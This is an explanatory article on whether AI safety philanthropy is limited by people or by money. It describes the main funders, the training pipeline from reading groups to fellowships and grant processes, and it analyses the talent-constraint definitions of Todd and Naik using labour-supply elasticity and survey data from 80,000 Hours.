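# Is AI safety short of people or short of money? The argument and its effect on grantmaking

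## Who pays for AI safety work, and how do people enter it?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Technical researchers look for training methods that make models act as their developers intend (alignment), study how models work internally (interpretability), and test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations). The rest of the field works on governance, which means developing laws, policies and technical standards and persuading governments and companies to adopt them.

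Most people in AI safety work for an AI company, a government, a university or a nonprofit. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay for their safety teams out of revenue and investors' money. Taxpayers fund bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. University research groups rely on a mix of public money and private grants. Nonprofits such as METR (which measures what AI models can do) and Redwood Research (which studies how to keep control of models that may not be trustworthy) depend heavily on donations, as does most training for newcomers. The long argument over whether AI safety is short of people or short of money is mainly about the nonprofits and the training, because philanthropists pay for both.

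The argument began in effective altruism, a social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded in 2011, gives career advice on that basis. In its early years it strongly encouraged "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, but according to the EA Forum it favoured working directly on problems from around 2015. Such advice depends partly on whether a cause has more use for another donor or another worker, so 80,000 Hours came to form views on what AI safety needed. 80,000 Hours (2025) has since narrowed its own efforts to AI.

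### The funders

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of the money. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said they had given more than $4 billion through the organisation, spread over about a dozen causes, including malaria, farm animals and AI. Its AI grants began in 2015. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a total of over $1 billion for 2025 alone. Of that total, more than $200 million came from other donors, and $157 million went to technical AI safety.

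The Long-Term Future Fund was at the other end of the scale. From 2017 it pooled donations and made small grants, many of them to individuals, for work on risks to humanity's long-run future, which over time came to mean mostly AI. EA Funds, the group of donor funds it belonged to, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. The fund's managers were part-time by design and spent most of their time running organisations or doing research and policy work. *Closing the LTFF* explains the theory behind this, that people who do the work are better placed to judge proposals for it. The managers closed the fund in 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has full-time staff and fills much the same niche, with grants typically ranging from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

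The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly organises the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It recommended $34.33 million of grants in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Much of the list is AI safety work, but it also includes a project on DNA security and one on feeding people after a disaster.

Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors. It offers grant recommendations to those who give more than $1 million a year, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, and runs its own funds for donors who would rather hand over the decision. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that its fund for AI raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months, to September 2025.

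The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders. It had closed by the end of that November, after the exchange went bankrupt.

### From a reading group to a first job

People in the field use the term "talent pipeline" for the sequence of groups, courses, fellowships and first jobs through which someone enters it. For example, Ana, a hypothetical computer science student in Zagreb, comes across 80,000 Hours online and decides that she would like to work on AI safety.

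Philanthropists pay for the career advice that 80,000 Hours gives free to people who want to enter the field. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, according to a disclaimer in that funder's entry on the 80,000 Hours job board.

Suppose Ana's university has a small AI safety group where students discuss introductory readings. The group needs little money, but it needs a syllabus and someone to help the organisers. In Europe, a network called ENAIS offers both. Lightspeed Grants, a grant programme initially funded mainly by Tallinn, backs ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, a programme for local groups that run a first course.

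Ana next takes a proper course. The best-known provider, BlueDot Impact, itself began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and BlueDot reports having trained over 10,000 people in 2026. Ana takes the 30-hour technical course online in a small group, and can do it over six weeks or in six days. The course is free, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. Donors, including Coefficient Giving, cover the cost, and BlueDot has raised $71 million in all.

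Ana now wants to try some research, perhaps by repeating a published experiment on a small model. The computing time for this costs money, though not much. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 small grants totaling just over $50,000, or about $650 each, mostly to people who had taken or taught BlueDot's courses. Most of the grants paid for computing and access to commercial models.

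Some people attend a bootcamp at this point. ML4Good (2026), which runs one series, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or a university group, and want to reach "a fellowship, a job, or an ambitious AI Safety project" sooner.

A fellowship is a paid programme of some weeks or months in which a newcomer works under an experienced mentor. Far more people apply than are admitted. The most prominent fellowship is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which started as a student side project at Stanford. Open Philanthropy gave it a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving, by 2026 MATS was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admitting 4 to 7% of applicants. If those figures hold for a single cohort, each one draws roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants. The Survival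 and Flourishing Fund, another backer, recommended $289,000 for MATS in 2025.

Suppose Ana gets in, but the fellowship ends before she has a job. She could go back to ordinary software work, or she could ask a funder to pay her living costs while she finishes her project and applies for jobs. People used to ask the Long-Term Future Fund for this kind of support. BlueDot Impact now offers "career transition grants" of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into AI safety.

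At the last step, her funding depends on who hires her. If Anthropic or Google DeepMind does, the company pays her salary and philanthropy is no longer involved. If a government institute does, taxes pay for it. If a nonprofit does, her salary will probably come from the same few donors who paid for her training.

Many people skip most of these steps. BlueDot pitches its technical course partly at researchers who already publish and only need to find out which safety problems suit them, and they may go straight from a doctorate to a safety team. But for someone who starts where Ana starts, much of the money along the way comes from two sources, the Tuna and Moskovitz fortune and Tallinn's. The argument about scarcity therefore matters in practice, because when the advisers to two or three donors change their minds about what the field lacks, the number of places on courses and fellowships,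 and of jobs afterwards, can change too.

### From a proposal to a payment

Suppose Ana does join a small American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its director wants money for two more researchers. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the five stages that would follow.

A nonprofit's director often doesn't apply to Coefficient Giving for a grant. The funder sometimes publishes open calls for proposals, and one in 2025 led to a large number of its technical safety grants. But typically a grant investigator on its staff notices the organisation and arranges a conversation. If the investigator likes what they hear, they write a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. This stage, called "strong interest", is meant to show whether senior staff would ever support the grant before anybody asks the nonprofit for detailed information.

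The investigator then asks what the new researchers would do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what the organisation would do with a larger or smaller sum. The investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the nonprofit's time. A complex or multi-year grant usually takes four to six months.

If the investigator still favours the grant, they expand the note into a full case and send it to their manager and the senior leadership. Coefficient Giving effectively decides at this third stage, conditional approval, which often takes only a week or two. Over 99.5% of the grants that reached this stage have been paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. Some grants bypass parts of the process. For example, renewals can skip the first stage, and certain senior staff can direct a small pool of money without the standard approvals.

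The fourth stage is mostly legal and logistical work. The company that employs most of Coefficient Giving's staff generally doesn't hold the money, so it sends a formal recommendation to a body that does, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. For an American nonprofit, the legal check can be as simple as confirming its charitable status in a tax database. A foreign nonprofit has to send founding documents and similar papers, a process that commonly takes 45 to 90 days, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. In 2024, the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities elsewhere.

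In total, Ana's employer could expect to wait two to four months from the start of the investigation until the money arrives. In the fifth stage, the investigator checks in, commonly every six months, and renewing the grant as it runs out requires another investigation. Most of the total wait is for one person's attention, and very little of it depends on whether the money exists. Each new grant needs some of that attention, whether it is worth $50,000 or $5 million.

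Other funders divide the work differently. Longview's staff also investigate, but the donor they advise makes the final decision unless the money comes from one of Longview's own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks each of its outside evaluators (twelve in 2025) to state, for every application, how much an extra dollar would be worth at each level of funding. Tallinn states in the same way how far he wants to defer to each evaluator. Software combines the two sets of judgements into proposed amounts, which he can adjust before they become final. Because a full round takes months, the fund also makes quick advances called speculation grants. In 2025, about $6 million of the recommended money had already reached organisations this way.

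Before 2022, career advisers and large funders generally thought AI safety had money but lacked people who could use it well. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, applicants and some grantmakers said the field was short of money. More recently, the reported shortage has been of experienced people. Organisations with budgets say they cannot find senior staff, and funders say they cannot find enough grantmakers.

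## What does it mean for a field to lack people rather than money?

Almost any nonprofit could use both another employee and another donation, so the claim that AI safety is short of people has to mean that it needs people more than money. Later writers argued over the version Benjamin Todd gave in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). He called a cause talent-constrained if one more paid worker with a particular talent would create much more progress than extra funding equal to that worker's salary.

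Write v for the value of what the new worker would do, s for the salary, and λ for the value of what one more dollar would do for the same cause. Todd's condition is then

v ≫ λs

where ≫ means "much greater than". The condition is easier to read after dividing both sides by λ, because v/λ is a sum of money: the donation that would do as much good as the hire. Suppose a nonprofit offers $150,000 for a researcher, and its director would rather have the researcher than any donation below $600,000. The hire is worth four times the salary, so the nonprofit is talent-constrained. If the director would accept $160,000 instead, it isn't, although she would still be pleased to find somebody.

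Todd doesn't specify who pays the salary. If the employer pays it from existing funds, the hire brings in v but uses up λs, for a net gain of v − λs. Comparing that gain with λs raises the break-even point from one salary to two. At $600,000 the verdict is the same either way. At $250,000 the two readings give opposite verdicts, so the answer depends on how much more "much more" means, and Todd didn't give a number.

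Todd restated the definition for economists in terms of elasticities. The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage by which output grows when the input grows by 1%. In this version, a cause is talent-constrained when its output responds much more strongly to the talent than to the money needed to pay for that talent at market rates. Suppose a field employs 100 researchers at $150,000 each, a wage bill of $15 million. Hiring 1% more researchers means one more person, who adds v, while 1% more of the wage bill is $150,000, which adds λs. The ratio of the two elasticities is v/(λs), so the two versions agree, but only if the money counted is the wage bill for that talent. If the field's total budget were $50 million, 1% of it would be $500,000, and using that figure would make the same field look less short of people.

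By 2018 80,000 Hours was sometimes using a different test. Its *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* calls an organisation talent-constrained when people who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. This test compares the value of the person's work with what they could donate, rather than with their salary. A recent graduate might donate $15,000 a year, and nearly any useful job is worth more than that. An organisation could therefore count as talent-constrained even while turning away good graduates because it couldn't pay them.

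### Why not offer more?

Todd's definition takes the salary as given, an assumption Vipul Naik had already questioned in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations* (2014). Naik called an organisation talent-constrained if it would rather have one superstar than enough money to hire several people at its current salaries. But then why doesn't it offer the superstar some of that money? If a researcher is worth $600,000 in donations and the job pays $150,000, the employer could double the offer and still be much better off. An employer that complains of a shortage without raising the salary seems to be offering too little.

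Naik considered five explanations for why employers who say they lack talent don't offer higher pay. The first is that they may not have the cash. A director can truthfully say she would give up a hypothetical $600,000 for the right person and still have no money to raise the offer. Naik thought "talent-constrained" was the wrong term for that case. The second is that the right people may not exist. He found this unconvincing, partly because superstars may never apply to an organisation that they see pays ordinary salaries, and partly because an employer who wants a kind of person that doesn't exist is thinking wishfully. Employers might also take a demand for high pay as a sign of weak commitment, which Naik thought could make sense for effective altruist organisations, or they might worry that unequal pay would hurt morale. His least charitable explanation was that employers and donors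 irrationally dislike high salaries.

Some people who were hiring for AI safety replied to Naik's essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranked morale first, the dislike of high salaries second and a real absence of people third. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's chief executive, agreed and said he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries himself. In retrospect, he thought his board had been right in two cases to be less timid. Two people from one small nonprofit are weak evidence about a whole field, but their accounts are more credible because they partly blamed themselves when they had good reason to blame the labour market.

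*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, a later essay on the EA Forum, defines an organisation as talent-constrained only if it can't reasonably easily hire the people it needs "despite offering competitive compensation". Many vacancies at nonprofits would fail that test. The essay argues that low pay would produce a shortage of experienced people in particular, because they have better-paid alternatives than recent graduates and are more likely to have children and mortgages. It suggests that if a good candidate could earn $75,000 at another nonprofit and $150,000 at a company, an offer of around $100,000 might attract people who would accept a pay cut but not give up half their income.

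The same complaint has appeared more recently in AI assurance, which involves checking that AI systems are safe to use. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, based on interviews with senior people in the field, blames employers for offering too little job security, authority and pay.

### What one more hire costs

There is a good reply to Naik, and it starts from his own point about morale. Suppose an employer pays all n of its researchers the same wage w, and can attract more only by raising w. Its wage bill is C = nw. When it hires one more person, the bill rises by the newcomer's wage and also by the raises that everyone else now gets:

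dC/dn = w + n(dw/dn)

The elasticity of labour supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay grows by 1%. In symbols, ε = (dn/dw)(w/n), so n(dw/dn) is equal to w/ε. Substituting that into the line above gives

marginal cost of a hire = w(1 + 1/ε)

With w = $150,000 and ε = 0.5, one more hire costs $150,000 × 3, or $450,000.

Ordinary arithmetic gives about the same result. At an elasticity of 0.5, an employer has to raise pay by 2% to get 1% more staff. An employer with 100 researchers on $150,000 each has to raise everyone's salary to $153,000 to hire one more. The new researcher's salary is $153,000 and the raises for the other 100 cost $300,000, for a total of $453,000. This is slightly more than the formula gives, because the formula is exact only for very small increases in staff. 80,000 Hours used a milder example, with an elasticity of 1, in which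 an employer with ten staff raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh, who then costs about twice the old salary.

Suppose the 101st researcher would do as much good as a $400,000 donation. The director would gladly give up a $300,000 donation for one more researcher at the current salary. She would also be right not to raise the salary, because that would cost her $450,000. These two positions are consistent, though Naik had trouble seeing how a sensible employer could hold both. Such an employer keeps hiring until the last researcher is worth $450,000, three times the salary. Todd's inequality can therefore hold for years at an organisation that has made no mistake about pay.

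The raises need not come from a sense of fairness either. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in response to Naik that once entirely self-interested staff know what their employer is willing to pay a colleague, they can ask for the same.

How much this explains depends on ε, and 0.5 is only an illustration. Economists have tried to measure ε for ordinary employers because it determines how far a company can hold wages down, which they call monopsony power. *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2021) collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies. According to a summary in *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (Fernández Salguero, 2025), the estimates vary a lot with the method. The median elasticity is 1.4 in studies that measure how employment responds to wages, and around 14 in studies that calculate it from how wages respond to employment. Estimates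 based on the best methods and corrected for publication bias come to about 7.1. The $150,000 researcher costs about $257,000 at the margin if the elasticity is 1.4, and about $171,000 if it is 7.1. So with ordinary elasticities, raises for existing staff could explain why a hire is worth 1.1 to 1.7 times the salary, but not four times.

The elasticity may well be lower in AI safety. 80,000 Hours argued that if potential employees don't care much about money, an employer can raise salaries a lot for a small gain. The studies also count it as a response to higher pay when a nonprofit raises its salaries and attracts a researcher from another nonprofit, even though AI safety as a whole gains nobody. Todd's definition is about a cause, so the relevant figure is the supply of people to the field. The closest evidence comes from research and development generally. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly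 Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that the supply of such workers in the United States was quite inelastic, so a significant fraction of extra government spending went into higher wages. AI safety has an advantage over a whole national research workforce because it can recruit from the much larger field of machine learning.

The derivation also assumes that everyone doing the same job gets the same pay. An employer who could pay only the new hire more would avoid most of the cost. But about a third of the respondents to a 2017 survey of effective altruist organisations worried that a higher salary for a new hire would mean raises for existing staff.

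### When higher pay doesn't bring the right people

Money can take a long time to produce more researchers, even for an employer with no worries about internal pay. In 2015 Todd argued that raising salaries for AI safety researchers wouldn't help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested. A higher salary today may persuade a student to start a doctorate, but that student will need years to finish it. In the podcast conversation *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) described the result as a temporary mismatch between the funding available and the number of people with the right profile. The argument is strongest over short periods, because a funder who could wait could pay to educate more researchers.

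Motivation is harder to buy. Todd gave the example of a donor who pays ordinary computer scientists to work on AI risks they don't care about. The donor can't easily tell from day to day whether the scientists are making progress, and the scientists may not be able to guess which questions the donor would think most important. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person pays another to act on their behalf but can't fully check the work. Once the donor has hired everyone who shares their aims, they must either stop funding work that is hard to monitor or pay much more to keep incentives aligned. Todd inferred that only people who care deeply about the subject are worth hiring. That seems too strong, because a well-defined job, such as maintaining the software for an evaluation, is much easier to check than open-ended research, so an employer can simply pay someone to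 do it.

Employers also have difficulty recognising good people. The writer Gwern Branwen, replying to Naik, suggested that employers lack people whose talent they can reliably diagnose, a smaller group than talented people. An employer that could suffer badly from one wrong hire will reject many candidates who would have done well. Higher pay may make good candidates harder to identify, since it also attracts people who are good at appearing talented. Another commenter thought an employer might get a worse pool of applicants at $300,000 than at $200,000. The difficulty of recognising talent matters most for work that depends on judgement, such as choosing which research question to pursue, because past results are weaker evidence of a candidate's judgement.

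Finally, new researchers usually need experienced supervisors, so an organisation with few supervisors can't take on many newcomers, whatever salary it offers.

These difficulties don't all have the same remedy. More fellowships might help if the obstacle is that training takes years, but they might only add applicants if employers can't recognise or supervise the people who already apply.

### Why both shortages can be real

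An organisation is funding-constrained if it has good projects and suitable people that it can't pay for, so a dollar there would do much more good than the same dollar elsewhere. Todd's condition instead compares a person with a dollar at the same place. An organisation can meet both conditions at once.

Suppose a dollar does one unit of good at a typical nonprofit and three units at a small evaluation group. A researcher there would cost $150,000 and do 1.8 million units of good. The group is funding-constrained, because a donor would do three times as much good by giving to it as to a typical nonprofit. It is also talent-constrained, because the salary money would otherwise do only 450,000 units of good, a quarter of what the researcher would do. 80,000 Hours described such an organisation as having a simple model that it could easily expand, but needing many expensive staff with a rare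 skill. Several organisations in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey reported being short of neither money nor talent. They may instead have been short of managers or of good ideas about what to do next.

*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* argues that a shortage of money often causes a shortage of people, because organisations with little money offer salaries that few experienced people will accept. The director of such an organisation may report a shortage of people even though more money would let it fill the job.

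Organisations that do similar work can differ in whether they lack people or money. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, describes two hypothetical organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has been hiring for a year without finding anybody suitable. The other has less than $1 million, can only just cover its costs, and can't afford to hire the several suitable people who have approached it. A survey would reach opposite conclusions about what the field lacks depending on which of the two it covered. The second organisation's applicants may have the wrong skills for the first, so referring them there might not solve the problem.

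80,000 Hours came to think the word "talent" was misleading. In 2018 it said work on AI needed, among others, machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and understood safety, people who could run a nonprofit of under 50 staff, and policy experts who could get influential government jobs. Someone excellent at one of these jobs can be useless at the others. By 2020 Todd was saying that many of the problems 80,000 Hours worked on were not short of young generalists. *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization*, written by a founder, likewise describes a mismatch between the people employers wanted and the people that groups working on talent tended to produce.

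Two funders can also correctly value the same person differently. Suppose a researcher with a salary of $150,000 would do 450,000 units of good. A large foundation that has already funded everything it likes might get one unit from its next dollar, so to that foundation she is worth three times her salary. A small fund that has just declined several excellent proposals might get three units from its next dollar, so to that fund she is worth exactly her salary. When a director or funder says that people are scarce, they may partly be reporting that they have plenty of money.

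Whether a field lacks people also depends on the period considered. Employers usually think about whom they need in the next year or so, but a student choosing a doctorate needs to know what the field will lack in five to twenty years. In 2018, 80,000 Hours noted that some jobs considered hard to fill a couple of years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers couldn't distinguish between the best of them.

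### Training and direct work in the same budget

Even if people are worth several times their salaries, funders can't conclude that they should spend more on training without knowing what it costs.

In this model, a single funder pays for training, direct work and the salaries of the people it recruits. Each dollar spent on direct work does λ units of good. A training programme spends c dollars for each person who enters the field because of it. Over their whole time in the field, that person does v units of good and earns s dollars in salary. Each recruit therefore brings a net gain of v − λs, so each dollar spent on training does (v − λs)/c units of good.

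If that is more than λ, the funder gains by moving money from direct work to training. As it does so, the programme has to admit less promising people, and the return to training falls. Direct work loses its least valuable projects, so the next dollar for it is worth more than before. The funder should stop when the two returns are equal:

(v − λs)/c = λ, or v = λ(s + c)

Suppose a fellowship costs $30,000 per participant, and one in ten participants enters the field because of it. Then c is $300,000. If recruits stay for three years at $150,000 a year, s is $450,000, and spending is balanced when the last recruit is worth a donation of $750,000, or 1.67 times their total salary. Even a funder that has divided its money perfectly would therefore find recruits worth much more than they are paid, and it would have no reason to expand the fellowship.

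So arguing for more training means arguing that funders have the balance wrong, which they easily could. The effects of training take years to appear, and no funder can observe v directly. A programme's successful alumni are evidence about its average participant, but the decision to expand depends on the last few it would admit. Money is also spread over several funders with different priorities, and some of it can't move between uses. Still, if experienced grantmakers are trying to equalise the returns, anyone who says that one kind of spending is several times better than the other ought to explain why those grantmakers haven't noticed.

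### What one would expect to see

The two kinds of shortage should leave different traces in the job market and in funders' decisions.

| Sign | If people are short | If money is short |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled posts | Employers with money keep posts open for a long time | Employers advertise few posts because they can't pay for them |
| Time to hire | Searches are long, and employers repeat failed hiring rounds | Employers quickly find someone suitable for each post |
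| Pay | Employers bid against each other and pay rises | Pay stays low, and some people work unpaid |
| Applicants above the bar | There are fewer than there are posts | There are more than there are posts |
| Good proposals declined | Funders decline few and have money left over | Funders decline many |
| Stated trades | Directors would give up several salaries' worth of donations for one hire | Directors would take a donation of about one salary instead |

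Unfilled posts are the easiest of these to count, but they fit both Naik's explanation and Todd's. An employer that pays too little will have vacancies however many good people there are. The count also leaves out the jobs that underfunded organisations would create if they had the money, so it makes the field look shorter of people than it is.

A slow hiring search might mean that candidates are rare, or only that the staff who assess them are busy. Pay is also a poor guide to whether people are scarce. Universities often have fixed pay scales, and nonprofits may hold salaries down to protect morale or please donors, so a shortage of people might never raise wages. When pay does rise, the cause may be that AI companies have raised theirs.

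A large number of applicants, which people who have been turned down for jobs often point to, is weak evidence that a field has enough people. According to 80,000 Hours, a typical application process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, so even an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would reject most of them. Nor does a low acceptance rate show that a job requires rare skills. One commenter on the 2018 article noted that Walmart's acceptance rate in Washington, DC, was around 2.6%, and few people would say that shop work requires them. The more relevant number is how many applicants could do the job, but only the employer has much information on that. The employer's judgement also depends partly on money. An organisation that can afford one hire will set a higher bar than one that can afford five, and may then describe as unsuitable four people it would have hired with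 more money.

A declined proposal is good evidence of a money shortage only if the proposal was strong and the funder declined it for lack of money. Applicants and funders will often disagree about whether a proposal was strong. The funder may also have declined it because no one was free to investigate it, or because the funder was saving for better opportunities later. A low number of declined proposals is ambiguous too, because people who expect a refusal don't apply.

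Todd recommended asking leaders in a cause how they would trade additional funding against potential hires, and this method comes closest to measuring his v/λ. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher, the lowest answer was around £100,000 and two were in the millions. But the question was hypothetical, and it asked about an especially good researcher, who may be worth far more than the next person an employer could hire.

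An organisation asked about a recent hire might also value that person more than the chance to recruit another, because losing an employee means paying for a new search, with its delays and the risk of a bad choice. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this problem with its own surveys. And because the figure is v/λ, a director with more money than she can use, and so a low λ, will give a high figure even for an ordinary hire.

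*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* recommends dropping such questions and asking employers about things they know: how hard it is to fill their posts, how their pay compares with what their staff could earn at companies, other nonprofits and other effective altruist organisations, and whether higher salaries or more recruiting would help. It also recommends asking about junior and senior hires separately. The answers are useful mainly in combination. An employer that matches company pay, has spent money on recruiting and still can't fill a post has good evidence that the right person is hard to find. If an employer pays 40% less than a company would and says it can't afford more, its vacancy is at least partly due to a shortage of money.

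## Why did advisers and funders conclude by 2021 that people were the shortage?

Benjamin Todd defined talent-constrained causes in 2015 and gave AI safety as an example. His evidence was one paragraph in 80,000 Hours' article on talent gaps. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had recently raised large grants for safety research, and Todd thought they might not find enough talented researchers to fill the posts. Elon Musk had donated $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which Todd described as its estimate of what the remaining good proposals needed. He also knew of other large donors, some of them billionaires, who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought too few existed. Others doubted that anyone could make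 progress and were waiting for someone to show that it was possible.

Most of this is hard to check, because Todd was predicting that the posts would be hard to fill and didn't name the waiting donors. A donor who says he would give if there were better researchers may be declining politely. But Open Philanthropy published two accounts of the Musk programme, and they complicate the story.

The Future of Life Institute planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's gift on its first round of grants, and nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy, whose staff read the applications, concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded, so it contributed $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the review panel counted among the strongest. The round funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates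 that about eight of them were below the funding cutoff before the extra contribution.

So the round at first had too little money to fund all the good proposals. A 20% increase ended that shortage, which supports Todd's view. Open Philanthropy judged that the applications still unfunded after the increase weren't among the strongest. But the number of strong proposals also depended on the size of the grants on offer. The institute told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might have been one reason some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out. Many of the projects ran for three years on around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Larger grants might have attracted more good applicants.

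By 2017, six of the eight extra projects seemed to have gone fairly well. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers who present work they would have done anyway as safety research. This fits Todd's point that it is hard to buy this kind of work from people who don't care about it. The programme officer who handled the round thought its results were worth the money, but was less sure they were worth the time he had spent on it.

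### Todd's forecast

Todd expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years, for reasons that concerned effective altruism as a whole. Many people who were earning to give had only just started their careers, and he estimated that their donations would rise about tenfold within a couple of years. Open Philanthropy was giving away tens of millions of dollars a year but might eventually have $8 billion to give. At a 5% return, $8 billion earns $400 million a year, and spending the principal over 40 years adds another $200 million a year, so Open Philanthropy would have to give several times as much as it did. Several other groups were collecting pledges from new donors.

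He knew of nothing comparable that would multiply the number of people doing the work. The money might attract newcomers, but they would need time to learn the skills and gain funders' trust. He was less sure that the imbalance would last, but suspected it would. In his experience, the movement's organisations found it easier to raise money from outsiders than to hire people who didn't share their outlook, and any donor can fill a funding gap once someone has found it.

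Some funders already thought this way. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, had said in 2013 that GiveWell was fairly well funded but short of knowledge, and that money couldn't easily buy people who knew how to get things done. However, Todd considered the effort to end factory farming short of money, because charities that promoted veganism had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers but no money to hire them.

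### Asking the people who hire

80,000 Hours next tried to measure the imbalance by surveying leaders of effective altruist organisations. Its *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports answers from 38 people, most of whom took the survey at an invitation-only meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism organised in Oakland. Its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports answers from 37 people. In 2019 the Centre worked with 80,000 Hours on a similar survey, and 33 of the 56 people invited replied.

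For the best-known question, leaders in 2018 had to think of "a typical recent Senior/Junior hire" and answer "how much financial compensation would you need to receive today, to make you indifferent" between keeping that person and seeing them "stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". The 2017 version asked instead about a recent hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for a further three years. Typical senior jobs were director of operations, director of research and chief executive, and typical junior ones were research assistant, events organiser and web developer.

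Leaders also rated how much funding and talent each limited their organisation, on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the average ratings.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered the survey | 38 | 37 | 33 |
| Median for a senior hire | $1 million | $3 million | Not reported |
| Median for a junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 | Not reported |
| Limited by funding | 1.1 | 1.5 | Little changed |
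| Limited by talent | 2.6 | 2.8 | Little changed |

The 2019 scale ran from 1 to 5. Converted to that scale, the 2018 averages would be 2.5 for funding and 3.8 for talent. The 2019 scale also had clearer definitions. An organisation that lacked only the money to hire many outstanding people was supposed to give itself a 1 for talent, the lowest score, whereas it might otherwise have reported a shortage of people.

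In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked one question directly about AI safety: how much should Open Philanthropy pay to add to the community one more person who could get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute? The median answer was $2.5 million. Only 18 people replied, and their answers depended on what they thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed it would fund similar work that year, and others that it would fund global health thirty years later.

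### What the senior figure would imply

If these numbers are right, one possible reason the organisations didn't raise their pay is that they would have had to give existing staff a raise too. One more hire would then have cost w(1 + 1/ε), where w is the wage and ε is the elasticity of labour supply. With that formula, one can work out how unresponsive to pay the supply of people would have to be for this explanation to hold.

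Let D be the donation that would make up for losing someone for three years, and let w be the cost of employing them for the same three years. Losing them also saves w, so the employer values them at D + w. A sensible employer keeps hiring until the last person is worth exactly what they cost:

D + w = w(1 + 1/ε)

Subtracting w from both sides leaves D = w/ε, or

ε = w/D

In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, written in 2021, Todd assumed that each employee cost an average of $100,000 a year, or $300,000 over three years. The 2017 median of $1 million then gives an elasticity of 0.3, and the 2018 median of $3 million, 0.1. At 0.1, an organisation would have to raise everyone's pay by 10% to get 1% more staff. Senior people may well cost more, but even at $200,000 a year the 2018 median implies an elasticity of only 0.2.

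For ordinary employers, even an elasticity of 1.4, which is a fairly low estimate, would put D at about $214,000, or one-fourteenth of the 2018 answer.

One of the leaders who answered in 2017 guessed that raising salaries by 50% might increase hiring by about 10%, an elasticity of roughly 0.2. With w at $300,000, that makes D $1.5 million, between the two senior medians. So at least one employer believed that the supply of people was about as unresponsive to pay as the survey implies. This is a single guess, though, and the same person thought that better pay might also make existing staff more productive and more likely to stay. The formula leaves out both benefits, which would make a raise more attractive.

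Other leaders gave different reasons for not offering higher pay. One said that qualified people "just don't really exist". Another worked at an institution that limited pay, and a third worried that high salaries would look bad to donors. A fourth thought the problem was learning to trust and train people, and that enough people could eventually do the work. One organisation had looked for a marketing expert but couldn't afford anyone of the quality it needed. Its leader hoped to find someone within effective altruism who would do the job for less. By Todd's definition, that post may have been unfilled mainly for lack of money.

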